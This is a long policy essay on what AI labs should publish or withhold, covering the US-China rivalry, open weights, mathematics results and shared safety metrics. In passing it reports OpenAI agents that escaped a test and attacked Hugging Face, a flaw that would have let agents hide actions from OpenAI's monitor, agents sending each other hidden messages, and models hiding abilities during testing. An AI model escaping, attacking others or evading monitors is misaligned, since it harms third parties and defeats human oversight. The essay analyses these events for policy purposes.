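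The percentages are only illustrative. Each state in the model chooses its level of safety once and cannot negotiate or attack. Hendrycks and colleagues see sabotage as the main danger, so they consider a large lead less safe than the race models imply. Bostrom also thinks openness about capabilities could help governments and the public prepare, another benefit the models leave out.

### Chinese labs' own publications

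Chinese labs publish many of their methods and model weights, so critics of American secrecy question what it protects. Global Times, a newspaper owned by China's Communist Party, cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the platform's downloads, more than American ones. Developers have made more than 113,000 models from the Qwen series by the Chinese company Alibaba. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told the newspaper that Chinese open-weight models challenge the technological and price monopoly of a few American firms.

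An American lab gains nothing by hiding a method that a Chinese lab has already published. But an American lab that is ahead may still have discoveries worth hiding. It can keep them secret while reading every Chinese paper, so it benefits from both countries' research. This advantage lasts only as long as Chinese labs keep publishing, and they could stop if their government decided that openness was helping the United States too much.

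Americans can learn more about Chinese AI than China can about American AI, because anyone can download and test the leading Chinese models, while the most capable American models are internal and secret. Chinese labs may have unpublished models too, but the Chinese government probably has more reason than the American government to wonder about the other's hidden models, which matters if suspicion could lead to sabotage.

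### How large a lead is enough

On a recent visit to Washington, Qian heard several people argue that the United States should get further ahead of China and would then be more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the answer in practice is always "the larger, the better", so China remains a reason against regulation however large the lead is.

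Qian argues that people fear being overtaken, even though tests have consistently shown Chinese models behind over the past year, because they treat other Chinese strengths, such as electricity and talent, as signs of a hidden advantage. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but cannot turn it into useful computing without enough advanced chips. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. She also doubts that China has an advantage in data, since Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and labs in both countries train largely on the same internet.

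Supporters of a larger lead could reply that nobody knows exactly how fast China will progress, so it is sensible to keep a margin. That is reasonable, but they would still need to decide how large the margin should be. They could start with the time needed for safety work, as in Bostrom's example. A lab that needs six months to test and secure a system might want a lead of eight or nine months, and could then explain the purpose of any further increase.

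The lead that Anthropic hopes for would also come late, because its scenario is set in 2028, when AI may already be doing all of the leading labs' research. Labs that wait for such a lead before slowing down may miss the period when they most need the extra time.

### The charge that safety talk protects American dominance

Several Chinese analysts think American companies talk about safety to protect their own position. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the leading companies were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for others. Liu Dian of Fudan University said that established companies could absorb the cost of audits and tests more easily than newcomers. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics thought Amodei's demands reflected a desire to preserve American technological dominance.

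The newspaper pointed out that Anthropic had disclosed plans for a very large share sale the day before Amodei's essay appeared and was still buying computing power on a large scale. Some in the United States shared this suspicion. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an industry to get rules that favour it.

Chinese officials made a related criticism more diplomatically. Asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global AI governance. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said in June that AI should not belong only to major countries.

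Part of the charge is true, because Amodei openly wants democracies to keep their lead. But a company can profit from a safety rule that is also necessary. OpenAI's agents did attack another company, even if Anthropic gains from saying so. Amodei is also asking American companies to accept limits before China does.

A lab that withholds a training method cannot easily prove that its motive is safety rather than profit. It can make this motive more believable by publishing research that improves safety but helps competitors little, and by letting outsiders examine what it withholds. In his November essay, Amodei argues that other companies can adopt safety methods once a lab publishes them. If Chinese labs could use these methods too, both countries would be safer, and Chinese analysts would have less reason to think that safety was only an excuse.

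China distrusted American safety proposals before this dispute. When American officials raised runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated it as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, later said that China naturally sees an American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

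### Secrecy, verification and the talks of 2026

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, secrecy would make it harder for each to check that the other was complying. Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty without verification would be useless, because each side would fear the other's hidden work and carry on with its own. Trackers could count chips and satellites could find large data centres, but neither could show whether a data centre was answering customers' questions or training a dangerous new model.

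A lab could let inspectors in without publishing its methods. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed observation planes over their territory. They suggest that an AI system could inspect a lab's code and commands and report only whether the lab had kept to the agreement, so that human inspectors would not learn the lab's secrets. They call the idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust the inspecting system. Labs could already test a simpler form of inspection in their own countries by admitting outside evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do.

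At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University (2026) saw the meeting as a step towards a more pragmatic framework and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. In September, officials from both countries discussed AI during trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive.

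Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two countries set up what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed to meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that they would also have a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Xi also called for more communication between the two countries' armed forces (Business Today, *Trump Xi meet*).

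The channel could be useful even if the dialogue leads to nothing else. If AI agents escaped from an American test and attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government. A quick and credible explanation could prevent retaliation. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, compared the need for such a channel to the need for Cold War links between Washington and Moscow, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. Greer added that most governments have no AI department, so it is not obvious whom to call.

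At a dinner in New York before another meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstanding and guard against shared risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called on the two countries to focus mainly on cooperation and manage their differences, 凤凰网 reports in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

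Methods for testing models are a sensible place to start, because they help both countries find dangers without revealing how to build a stronger model. Access to technology will be harder to discuss. Greer called the most advanced American chips "crown jewels" and said they had not been part of the September talks. Yet in 2024 the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss export controls more than anything else, and Amodei wants to keep those controls while Washington seeks China's cooperation on safety. China may see little reason to accept limits on AI from a country that is also trying to keep it behind.

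## Objections to secrecy that apply to all three concerns

Chinese critics say the labs' secrecy protects American dominance. Critics in the United States also distrust it, mostly for other reasons. Some of their objections depend on the harm a lab fears, as the marginal-risk argument does for weapons. Others apply whether the lab fears runaway AI, terrorists or China. These are that secrecy can concentrate power, slow safety research and leave errors uncorrected, and that it gives companies a respectable excuse for protecting their products.

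### Power over the frontier

A lab that keeps its best methods and models to itself can do things nobody else can, and outsiders have no good way to find out what those things are. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues that people who worry about AI safety have accepted this too readily. He agrees that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but he objects that a handful of private companies now decide who can work at the frontier and which research they can do there.

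One of Konwinski's examples is an Anthropic policy that could quietly make its product give worse answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Researchers complained, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski minds the policy less than the fact that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make". Delangue and Buterin made similar complaints when two labs decided how much to tell the public about the encryption weaknesses.

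AI labs already have much better tools for mathematics than other mathematicians do. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consults on how to release its results warned that research on proprietary internal models could create a two-tier system in which labs get ahead of the rest of the field, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. The group asked the labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use.

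Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, writes in *Getting Access* that he has heard of a small group of American theoretical physicists arranging preferred access to models and computing power from three frontier labs. He also heard that a recent workshop in Santa Barbara limited some panels to academics because participants feared that the labs would take their ideas and exploit them with better models. These reports are hearsay, but the fear is understandable after Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI over the Navier–Stokes problem.

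Konwinski compares AI to the early internet. Large telecom and computing companies had strong incentives to build closed networks, but people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed open protocols that anyone could build on, and whole industries followed. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because building a website took only an ordinary computer, while the full cost of training a new frontier model is, by Konwinski's own estimate, in the billions of dollars.

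Even if labs published everything tomorrow, the developers with the most chips would still be far ahead. They would also benefit most from methods that work better at larger scale. Published weights spread power more widely than papers do, because a well-funded university could perhaps afford the chips to run a model like Kimi K3. But people who download a model still depend on someone else to pay for the next one.

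Open-source software relies on programmers who donate their time, but Artzi (2026) argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that a training run is harder to donate because hardware and energy make up much of its cost. If open-weight developers also rely on distillation, closed labs are paying for much of their progress. Yoav Artzi is a Cornell professor and discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind.

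Konwinski proposes a research commons with public and charitable funding, its own large supply of chips and access to the best models. He doesn't expect it to match the labs' budgets, but hopes that researchers with less computing power would find designs and safety methods that the labs overlook. So he is asking for much more than publication, and he says he does not want openness at all costs.

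The objection supports letting outsiders check the labs more strongly than it supports helping everyone match them. Outside evaluators can examine a model without owning a data centre. Their access would not stop a company from using its lead to dominate an industry, but it would make a dangerous ability or a loss of control harder to hide.

### Safety research behind closed doors

Secrecy limits what researchers outside the labs can study. When OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users in 2024, for example, it kept outsiders from testing whether that reasoning reliably showed what the model was about to do.

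Labs may also keep safety methods from each other. The 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. The work he saw mostly dealt with practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company did publish most of its research on threats to human survival, but Steven Adler, a former employee, had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such threats. All three could be right, since they had different jobs and were describing different research. A senior Anthropic researcher said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything.

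Much of the safety research that labs keep internal goes unpublished for mundane reasons. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a busy team could spend on the next model, and many useful safety improvements are small pieces of engineering that nobody thinks are worth a paper. The essay states confidently that labs keep some safety research internal but is much more tentative about why.

Still, a lab can gain by keeping a safety method to itself. Business customers may prefer the only model that reliably follows the rules, and if the law becomes stricter, the lab that can comply first will win sales. A lab may also hide a method that works but costs too much to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the lab hasn't adopted it.

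Makers of driverless cars already treat knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage to some extent. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found this view among many of the people they interviewed in the industry about why companies rarely share crash data.

Suppose one lab discovers how to stop AI agents from cheating on tests and keeps the method secret. Other labs then release agents that cheat, or spend months solving the same problem. Outside researchers may avoid the problem because they assume the labs have dealt with it. Secrecy has some benefit, because a lab that cannot copy its competitor's safety work has to build its own safety team. That team will probably understand its methods better than if it had copied them, and its members will not be working on making models more powerful. This benefit seems small compared with the duplicated work.

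Secrecy can also leave the most careful people unprepared. If cautious people avoid discussing where AI is heading while everyone else discusses it freely, those thinking about safety may be the last to learn of new developments. In spring 2023, hobbyists released programs such as AgentGPT, which let a language model set itself tasks and carry them out one after another. Some alignment researchers had expected this because they followed work on capabilities closely, but it surprised many others.

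The main reply is that some safety research makes AI more capable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, and some helps criminals get around a model's safeguards. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has also raised the possibility that models trained on papers about AI misbehaviour become more likely to misbehave.

These are good reasons to withhold particular findings, but not most safety work, because much of it would do little to improve a competitor's capabilities. When OpenAI explained how the agents that attacked Hugging Face had communicated, it gave other labs something specific to look for in their own systems, and nobody could use the explanation to train a stronger model.

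Labs can also share findings with each other without publishing them. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The published terms do not appear to cover methods for dealing with these dangers, so a lab could warn its competitors about a problem without sharing its solution.

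### Errors and the Yang-Mills manuscript

Outsiders cannot correct a claim without access to the evidence for it. OpenAI released its mathematical results in several ways in autumn 2026, so readers can compare what happened to the errors. Nobody withheld any of these results as dangerous, so the comparison concerns only how secrecy affects checking.

In early October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on hundreds of open problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that three were withdrawn within two days, after experts found a significant error, and that others needed corrections. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the rest to be right or fixable, but thinks some contain serious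 errors.

On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the computer-checked Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution did not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. The team could find the mismatch because OpenAI had published both. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

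OpenAI handled its next physics result differently. Physicists use Yang-Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems requires a proof that the theory exists as consistent mathematics and that it predicts no massless particles (the mass gap). On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved existence. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, the company published its new results in mathematics and computer science but left the release of the physics material to outside physicists. The five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, kept the 1,147-page manuscript private because they first wanted to be convinced that it was correct.

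Mathematicians objected that this left them with only a press release. OpenAI's own advisory group called for immediate publication. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), Woit complained that he could not tell what OpenAI had proved. In its announcement, OpenAI also promised "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics" but did not explain what that meant.

On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied about Yang-Mills theory and published about a million lines of Lean code. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they still withheld the manuscript, which they did not claim to understand fully, and gave no reason at the time. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to work on the code and had begun producing their own explanations.

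Once Woit could see the theorem, he could make a specific objection. He argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that OpenAI's proof relies on compactness alone, which the official description of the prize problem excludes. Such a proof shows that a series of ever finer approximations must have some limit, but establishes little about that limit. The committee judged that the model had solved the first half of the problem, and Edward Witten, who helped write the official description, called the result a "very important milestone". The computer check established that the proof is valid, but people disagree about whether the theorem is the one the prize asks for.

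The physicists released everything else on 25 November and defended the delay. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that OpenAI's first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the model had constructed Yang-Mills theory and not something else. They devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work it built on. They argue that such faults justify a short, fixed delay, so that a result can appear with an account of what it does and does not establish. They point out that arXiv, the website where most physicists post their papers, also holds submissions for a few days while moderators look at them.

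They conceded, however, that a group that delays results should not also set the policy on delays. They will release whatever OpenAI sends them, labeled as not yet assessed, until physicists have discussed the matter openly.

The faults they found were real, but the comparison with arXiv leaves out the fact that OpenAI's claims had already been in the news for a month. A moderator who holds back a paper also holds back its claims. Once the remaining material was public, Woit pointed out that the supposed completion of the Standard Model had no Higgs field, the part of the theory that gives particles their mass. Anyone with the manuscript could have noticed this on 26 October. The label also shows that the physicists could both check the material and publish it.

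A lab that withholds a dangerous result can't use such a label. The episode is mildly encouraging for that kind of secret, because a small group with full access found serious faults in about two weeks. But OpenAI chose the group, and critics doubted its members were the right experts.

Secrecy about failures can also mislead people, even if every published result is correct. OpenAI says its model could not solve thousands of problems, and Sutherland wants the company to publish them. If the model failed on 3,000, for example, the 372 groups of results that OpenAI published in October would mean a success rate of about 11%. Without the real number, a government trying to judge how fast AI research could speed up sees only the successes.

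### Commercial secrecy and safety

A company that would withhold a result anyway, to protect its products, can claim it is doing so for safety. Outsiders find this hard to disprove because the evidence is in the withheld result.

Google restricted publication of its AI research without citing safety as the reason. It had published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. In February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. The Washington Post reported the change that May.

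In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had further restricted publication. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former employees said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

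In 2026, labs likewise announce impressive results quickly but are slower to explain how they got them. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes hard mathematics as an unusual form of marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, so commercial interest can encourage publication as well as secrecy. Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, a model that solved three difficult competition problems in 2024. Jim Portegies of the Eindhoven University of Technology told Scientific American that researchers are becoming more secretive because there is now so much commercial interest. Woit proposes in *A Modest Proposal* (2026) that anyone who uses AI agents to prove a theorem should explain in detail how, just as experimental scientists describe their equipment.

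Advocates of openness also have interests at stake. Artzi notes that Nvidia would benefit if many companies trained models and none grew large enough to design its own chips, that Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models, and that academics like himself need open models for their research. Rejecting arguments because the people making them have a financial interest would therefore rule out arguments on both sides.

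Whether a published method would help a terrorist depends on the method and the terrorist, not on whether the lab profits from withholding it. A lab can also have several motives at once. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor o1's raw reasoning as reasons for hiding that reasoning, and the commercial reason does not make the monitoring one false.

A lab's motives affect how far outsiders should trust a claim they cannot check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the results at each of two labs are dangerous, and that both labs withhold all of those. The first lab also withholds half of its harmless results for commercial reasons and calls them dangerous, so only 18% of what it withholds is dangerous. The second lab does this with 5% of its harmless results, so 69% of what it withholds is dangerous. The individual arguments for secrecy may be equally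 good at both labs, but outsiders have much more reason to believe the second lab when it says it is withholding a result for safety.

Outsiders can get some idea of a lab's motive from how it treats different kinds of results:

| Decision | A lab worried about harm | A lab protecting its business |
|---|---|---|
| When to publish a withheld method | Once a defence is ready | Once the product is on sale or rivals have caught up |
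| A harmless result that makes its model look bad | Publishes it | Holds it back |
| A safety method that would help rivals little with capabilities | Shares it | Keeps it |
| A dangerous ability that customers would pay for | Restricts it | Sells it |

Google's 2023 policy belongs in the right-hand column because it made publication depend on products. Reluctance to publish papers unflattering to Gemini belongs there too, if the former employees described it accurately. Neither is much evidence about whether Google has good reasons to withhold some other paper.

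Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview fits the left-hand column better, since the company gave up sales to most customers. But the restriction also brought Anthropic a lot of publicity and gave several of the world's largest companies a reason to work with it. The safety motive is easier to believe here because outsiders could test the model themselves.

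## What to publish and what to hold back: rules in use and where the concerns conflict

Even a lab with no commercial motive would struggle to write one publication policy that addresses all three concerns. The same model weights can help a terrorist make a virus and help an outside researcher learn how to control AI. The table shows, for each concern, what someone with only that concern would recommend. In the contested cells, people who share the concern could still disagree.

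| What a lab might publish | Runaway AI | Misuse by non-state actors | US-China conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Withhold | Little at stake, unless it works on small models | Contested: secrecy protects the lead but feeds suspicion |
| Safety method | Publish | Publish, unless it shows how to remove safeguards | Contested: sharing prevents accidents in China but may strengthen its AI |
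| Capability measurement | Contested: publishing warns the public but may guide competitors | Publish, without pointing to the best tool for an attack | Contested: depends on how close the race is |
| Incident report | Publish | Publish once the lab has fixed the flaw | Contested: publishing prevents misunderstandings but exposes weak points |
| Model weights | Contested: publishing helps safety research but spreads capable AI | Withhold above a dangerous level of ability | Withhold if the rival has nothing as good |
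| Dangerous scientific result | Little at stake | Withhold until a defence is in place | Contested: secrecy gives an advantage but may cause alarm |

### Arguments over the contested cells

Withholding a training method preserves the American lead over China, but that lead might frighten Beijing into sabotage, and publishing the method would narrow it. For any single method, the case for withholding seems stronger. American labs already keep most of their methods secret, so withholding one more would hardly change what Beijing suspects, while one good paper could save Chinese labs months of work.

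Safety methods are harder to judge. Americans would also suffer if a Chinese lab lost control of its AI, which is a reason to give Chinese labs any method that makes this less likely. But a method that makes AI agents follow instructions reliably would also make them better hackers for the Chinese government. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers this danger, as well as the risks that cooperation could leak sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. For example, tests of whether a model can help build weapons may contain national security information.

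Whether to share a method with China probably depends on what the method does. A tool that detects agents sending each other hidden messages reveals a problem without making the agents more capable, so sharing it carries little risk. Whether to share a way to keep agents working reliably for days is much harder to decide.

Even people who worry only about runaway AI disagree about measurements of capability. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data to find out how much faster the company's AI was improving. Test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration, which its team had not expected to be substantial. Someone looking only at public models could still argue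 that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

Without the internal figures, even specialists misjudged how fast AI was speeding up. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. These findings are a strong argument for publishing such measurements.

But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version of its roughly 100-page report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said explaining what drives the acceleration was commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a good reason to withhold the causes, since a full explanation would come close to describing a training method. It is a weaker reason to withhold the rate of progress,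 because knowing the rate doesn't show a competitor how to match it. METR said the redactions prevented it from giving more detailed estimates of that rate.

Incident reports raise a problem of timing. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Publishing the details before OpenAI fixed the flaw could have helped intruders and any agent that came across the report online. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, though the evaluators have not verified this.

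A detailed report might also show Chinese hackers where a lab is weak. But if the lab says nothing, Beijing could mistake an accident for an attack. The lab could address both concerns by sending a short notice immediately and the technical details after it has fixed the weakness.

The last contested cell in the right-hand column concerns results such as the encryption weaknesses of December 2026. Withholding them may help American intelligence agencies, but it could also alarm China's leaders if they suspect that the US can read their military messages. If the labs named the affected algorithms, as Buterin asked, Chinese organisations could protect themselves too. People who mainly want to avoid war would welcome that, but people who want American superiority would not.

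### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measurement that labs usually treat as a trade secret. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5, which shows how well each predicts text after pre-training. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

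log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. A score of L means that the model gave the correct token an average probability of e^(−L), using the geometric mean. The figures below come from OpenAI, except Microsoft's. The percentages assume natural logarithms, the usual choice.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
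|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The differences look small, but Pachocki thinks they correspond to new abilities that nobody could have predicted from the numbers. He proposed that labs agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can monitor AI better, for example with a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date.

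Pachocki wrote that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. He did not explain how OpenAI had achieved the improvements or release the details of GPT-4 that the company had withheld in 2023.

Competitors could still learn something from the figures. As Mowshowitz points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from post-training. The scores then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. A rival that had concluded pre-training was nearly exhausted would learn that it still produced gains. The effect is probably smaller than when GPT-3 appeared, because most large labs were still working on pre-training.

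The same pattern is a weakness in the proposed limit, because a cap on log-perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pachocki accepts that the measure misses what models gain from reasoning step by step, which is one reason he wants other measurements too. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used little text for the test.

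Comparing labs is difficult because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. OpenAI measured its models on its own unpublished code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft could report a comparable figure only because it has access to that code and divides text the same way. Its score was close to the score of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other labs might need a shared dataset and a measure based on bytes, since the number of bytes in a text does not depend on how a lab divides it.

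Comparable scores would make a limit enforceable, but close competitors would also learn exactly how close they are. In the race models, this knowledge can lead both sides to cut safety. Publishing scores therefore seems safest as part of an agreement to limit development. Labs could start with scores that show only their own progress over time, which Mowshowitz considers the most important information for now.

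Many people who work on AI safety welcomed the disclosure. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would do the same, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, remarked that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, argued that the figures could not be very sensitive commercially if OpenAI was willing to release them. His argument goes too far, because OpenAI acknowledged a drawback to releasing them and did so anyway. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to publish its own scores but noted that the company had just sold shares to the public and securities law might make publishing them risky before 14 December.

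### Greenblatt's case for tolerating open weights

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that releasing some dangerous models could kill many people and still make the world safer. He made this argument in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* in 2025, after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. He asked whether people who mainly fear runaway AI should oppose open-weight models with that level of ability.

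Greenblatt estimates that such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with a world where only well-protected closed models had the ability. Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. He estimates that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and thinks open weights would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would account for 30,000 deaths a year, so the rest must come from a somewhat larger increase, worse pandemics or attacks that inspire others. He calls the figure quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are.

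The damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year if each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, so he would consider the release harmful if nothing else mattered.

But Greenblatt also puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, from takeover and other causes, or about 1.6 billion of 8.2 billion people. A year of open weights would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced this toll by one part in 16,000. He thinks it probably would, because researchers outside the labs could study and retrain capable models, and the public would see what AI can do.

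Because the possible catastrophe is so large, the argument depends heavily on whether open weights help or hurt. If they raised the risk of takeover by one part in 16,000, the expected deaths would double. Greenblatt concedes that open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable. Commenters added that a country like North Korea could retrain a model it could not have built. They also noted that a model might hide dangerous abilities during tests and spread out of control once anyone could download it.

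Another commenter doubted the benefit to research because they had found little evidence that safety researchers used the full-sized DeepSeek models. The researchers mostly used much smaller ones, which a developer could release without releasing its best model. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time. Open weights would add less if labs gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

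Greenblatt does not campaign for release, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also advises people worried about takeover not to campaign against it at this level of ability, partly because open models are popular and the fight would damage them politically. He would rather press companies to keep their safety promises, filter virology out of training data and support stricter screening of DNA orders. He guesses that filtering might cut the risk by half or two-thirds, and much better screening could remove most of it until AI can help with advanced weapons research.

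Greenblatt expects open weights to become harmful once models can speed up AI research significantly, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. METR's study suggests that Anthropic's internal models are near that point. If AI caused most of a doubling in the speed of progress, AI alone sped it up roughly 1.5-fold, although METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, not algorithms directly. Open-weight models trail Anthropic's internal models by months, and few of their users have as much computing power as Anthropic, but Greenblatt's argument may not cover the best open-weight models of 2027.

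### Labels, objections and review boards

Few results come with estimates like Greenblatt's, so organisations need a rule for results they are unsure about. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published an internal policy that classes each project as secret, private or public. Only named people may know about a secret project, and only members of specified groups, such as the staff of another organisation, may know about a private one. Any new project that might conceivably make AI more capable starts as secret, much as under MIRI's policy.

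Conjecture's policy uses a calculation to explain why the list of people who know a secret should be short. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^30, or 21%. Even at 99% each, it is only 74%.

Under Conjecture's policy, a secret project can become private only if all its members and a coordinator agree. To then make it public, every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree. This prevents one overoptimistic person from releasing a result alone, but it also lets one overcautious person block a useful one. The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of very capable AI, so it would not apply to a result that helped terrorists without advancing AI. Conjecture promised to review the policy every quarter, but it does not appear to have published the results of any review, and it is unclear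 whether the policy is still in force.

*How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the more elaborate system of labels that METR was using in February 2026, with six levels from public to restricted to a few staff. These labels mainly protect other organisations' secrets, while Conjecture's were meant to keep its own discoveries from doing harm. METR's researchers refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Staff are also warned not to confirm that they lack access to a model, because outsiders could work out by elimination which models they do have. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. It also disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and probed its systems earlier in 2026, but it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

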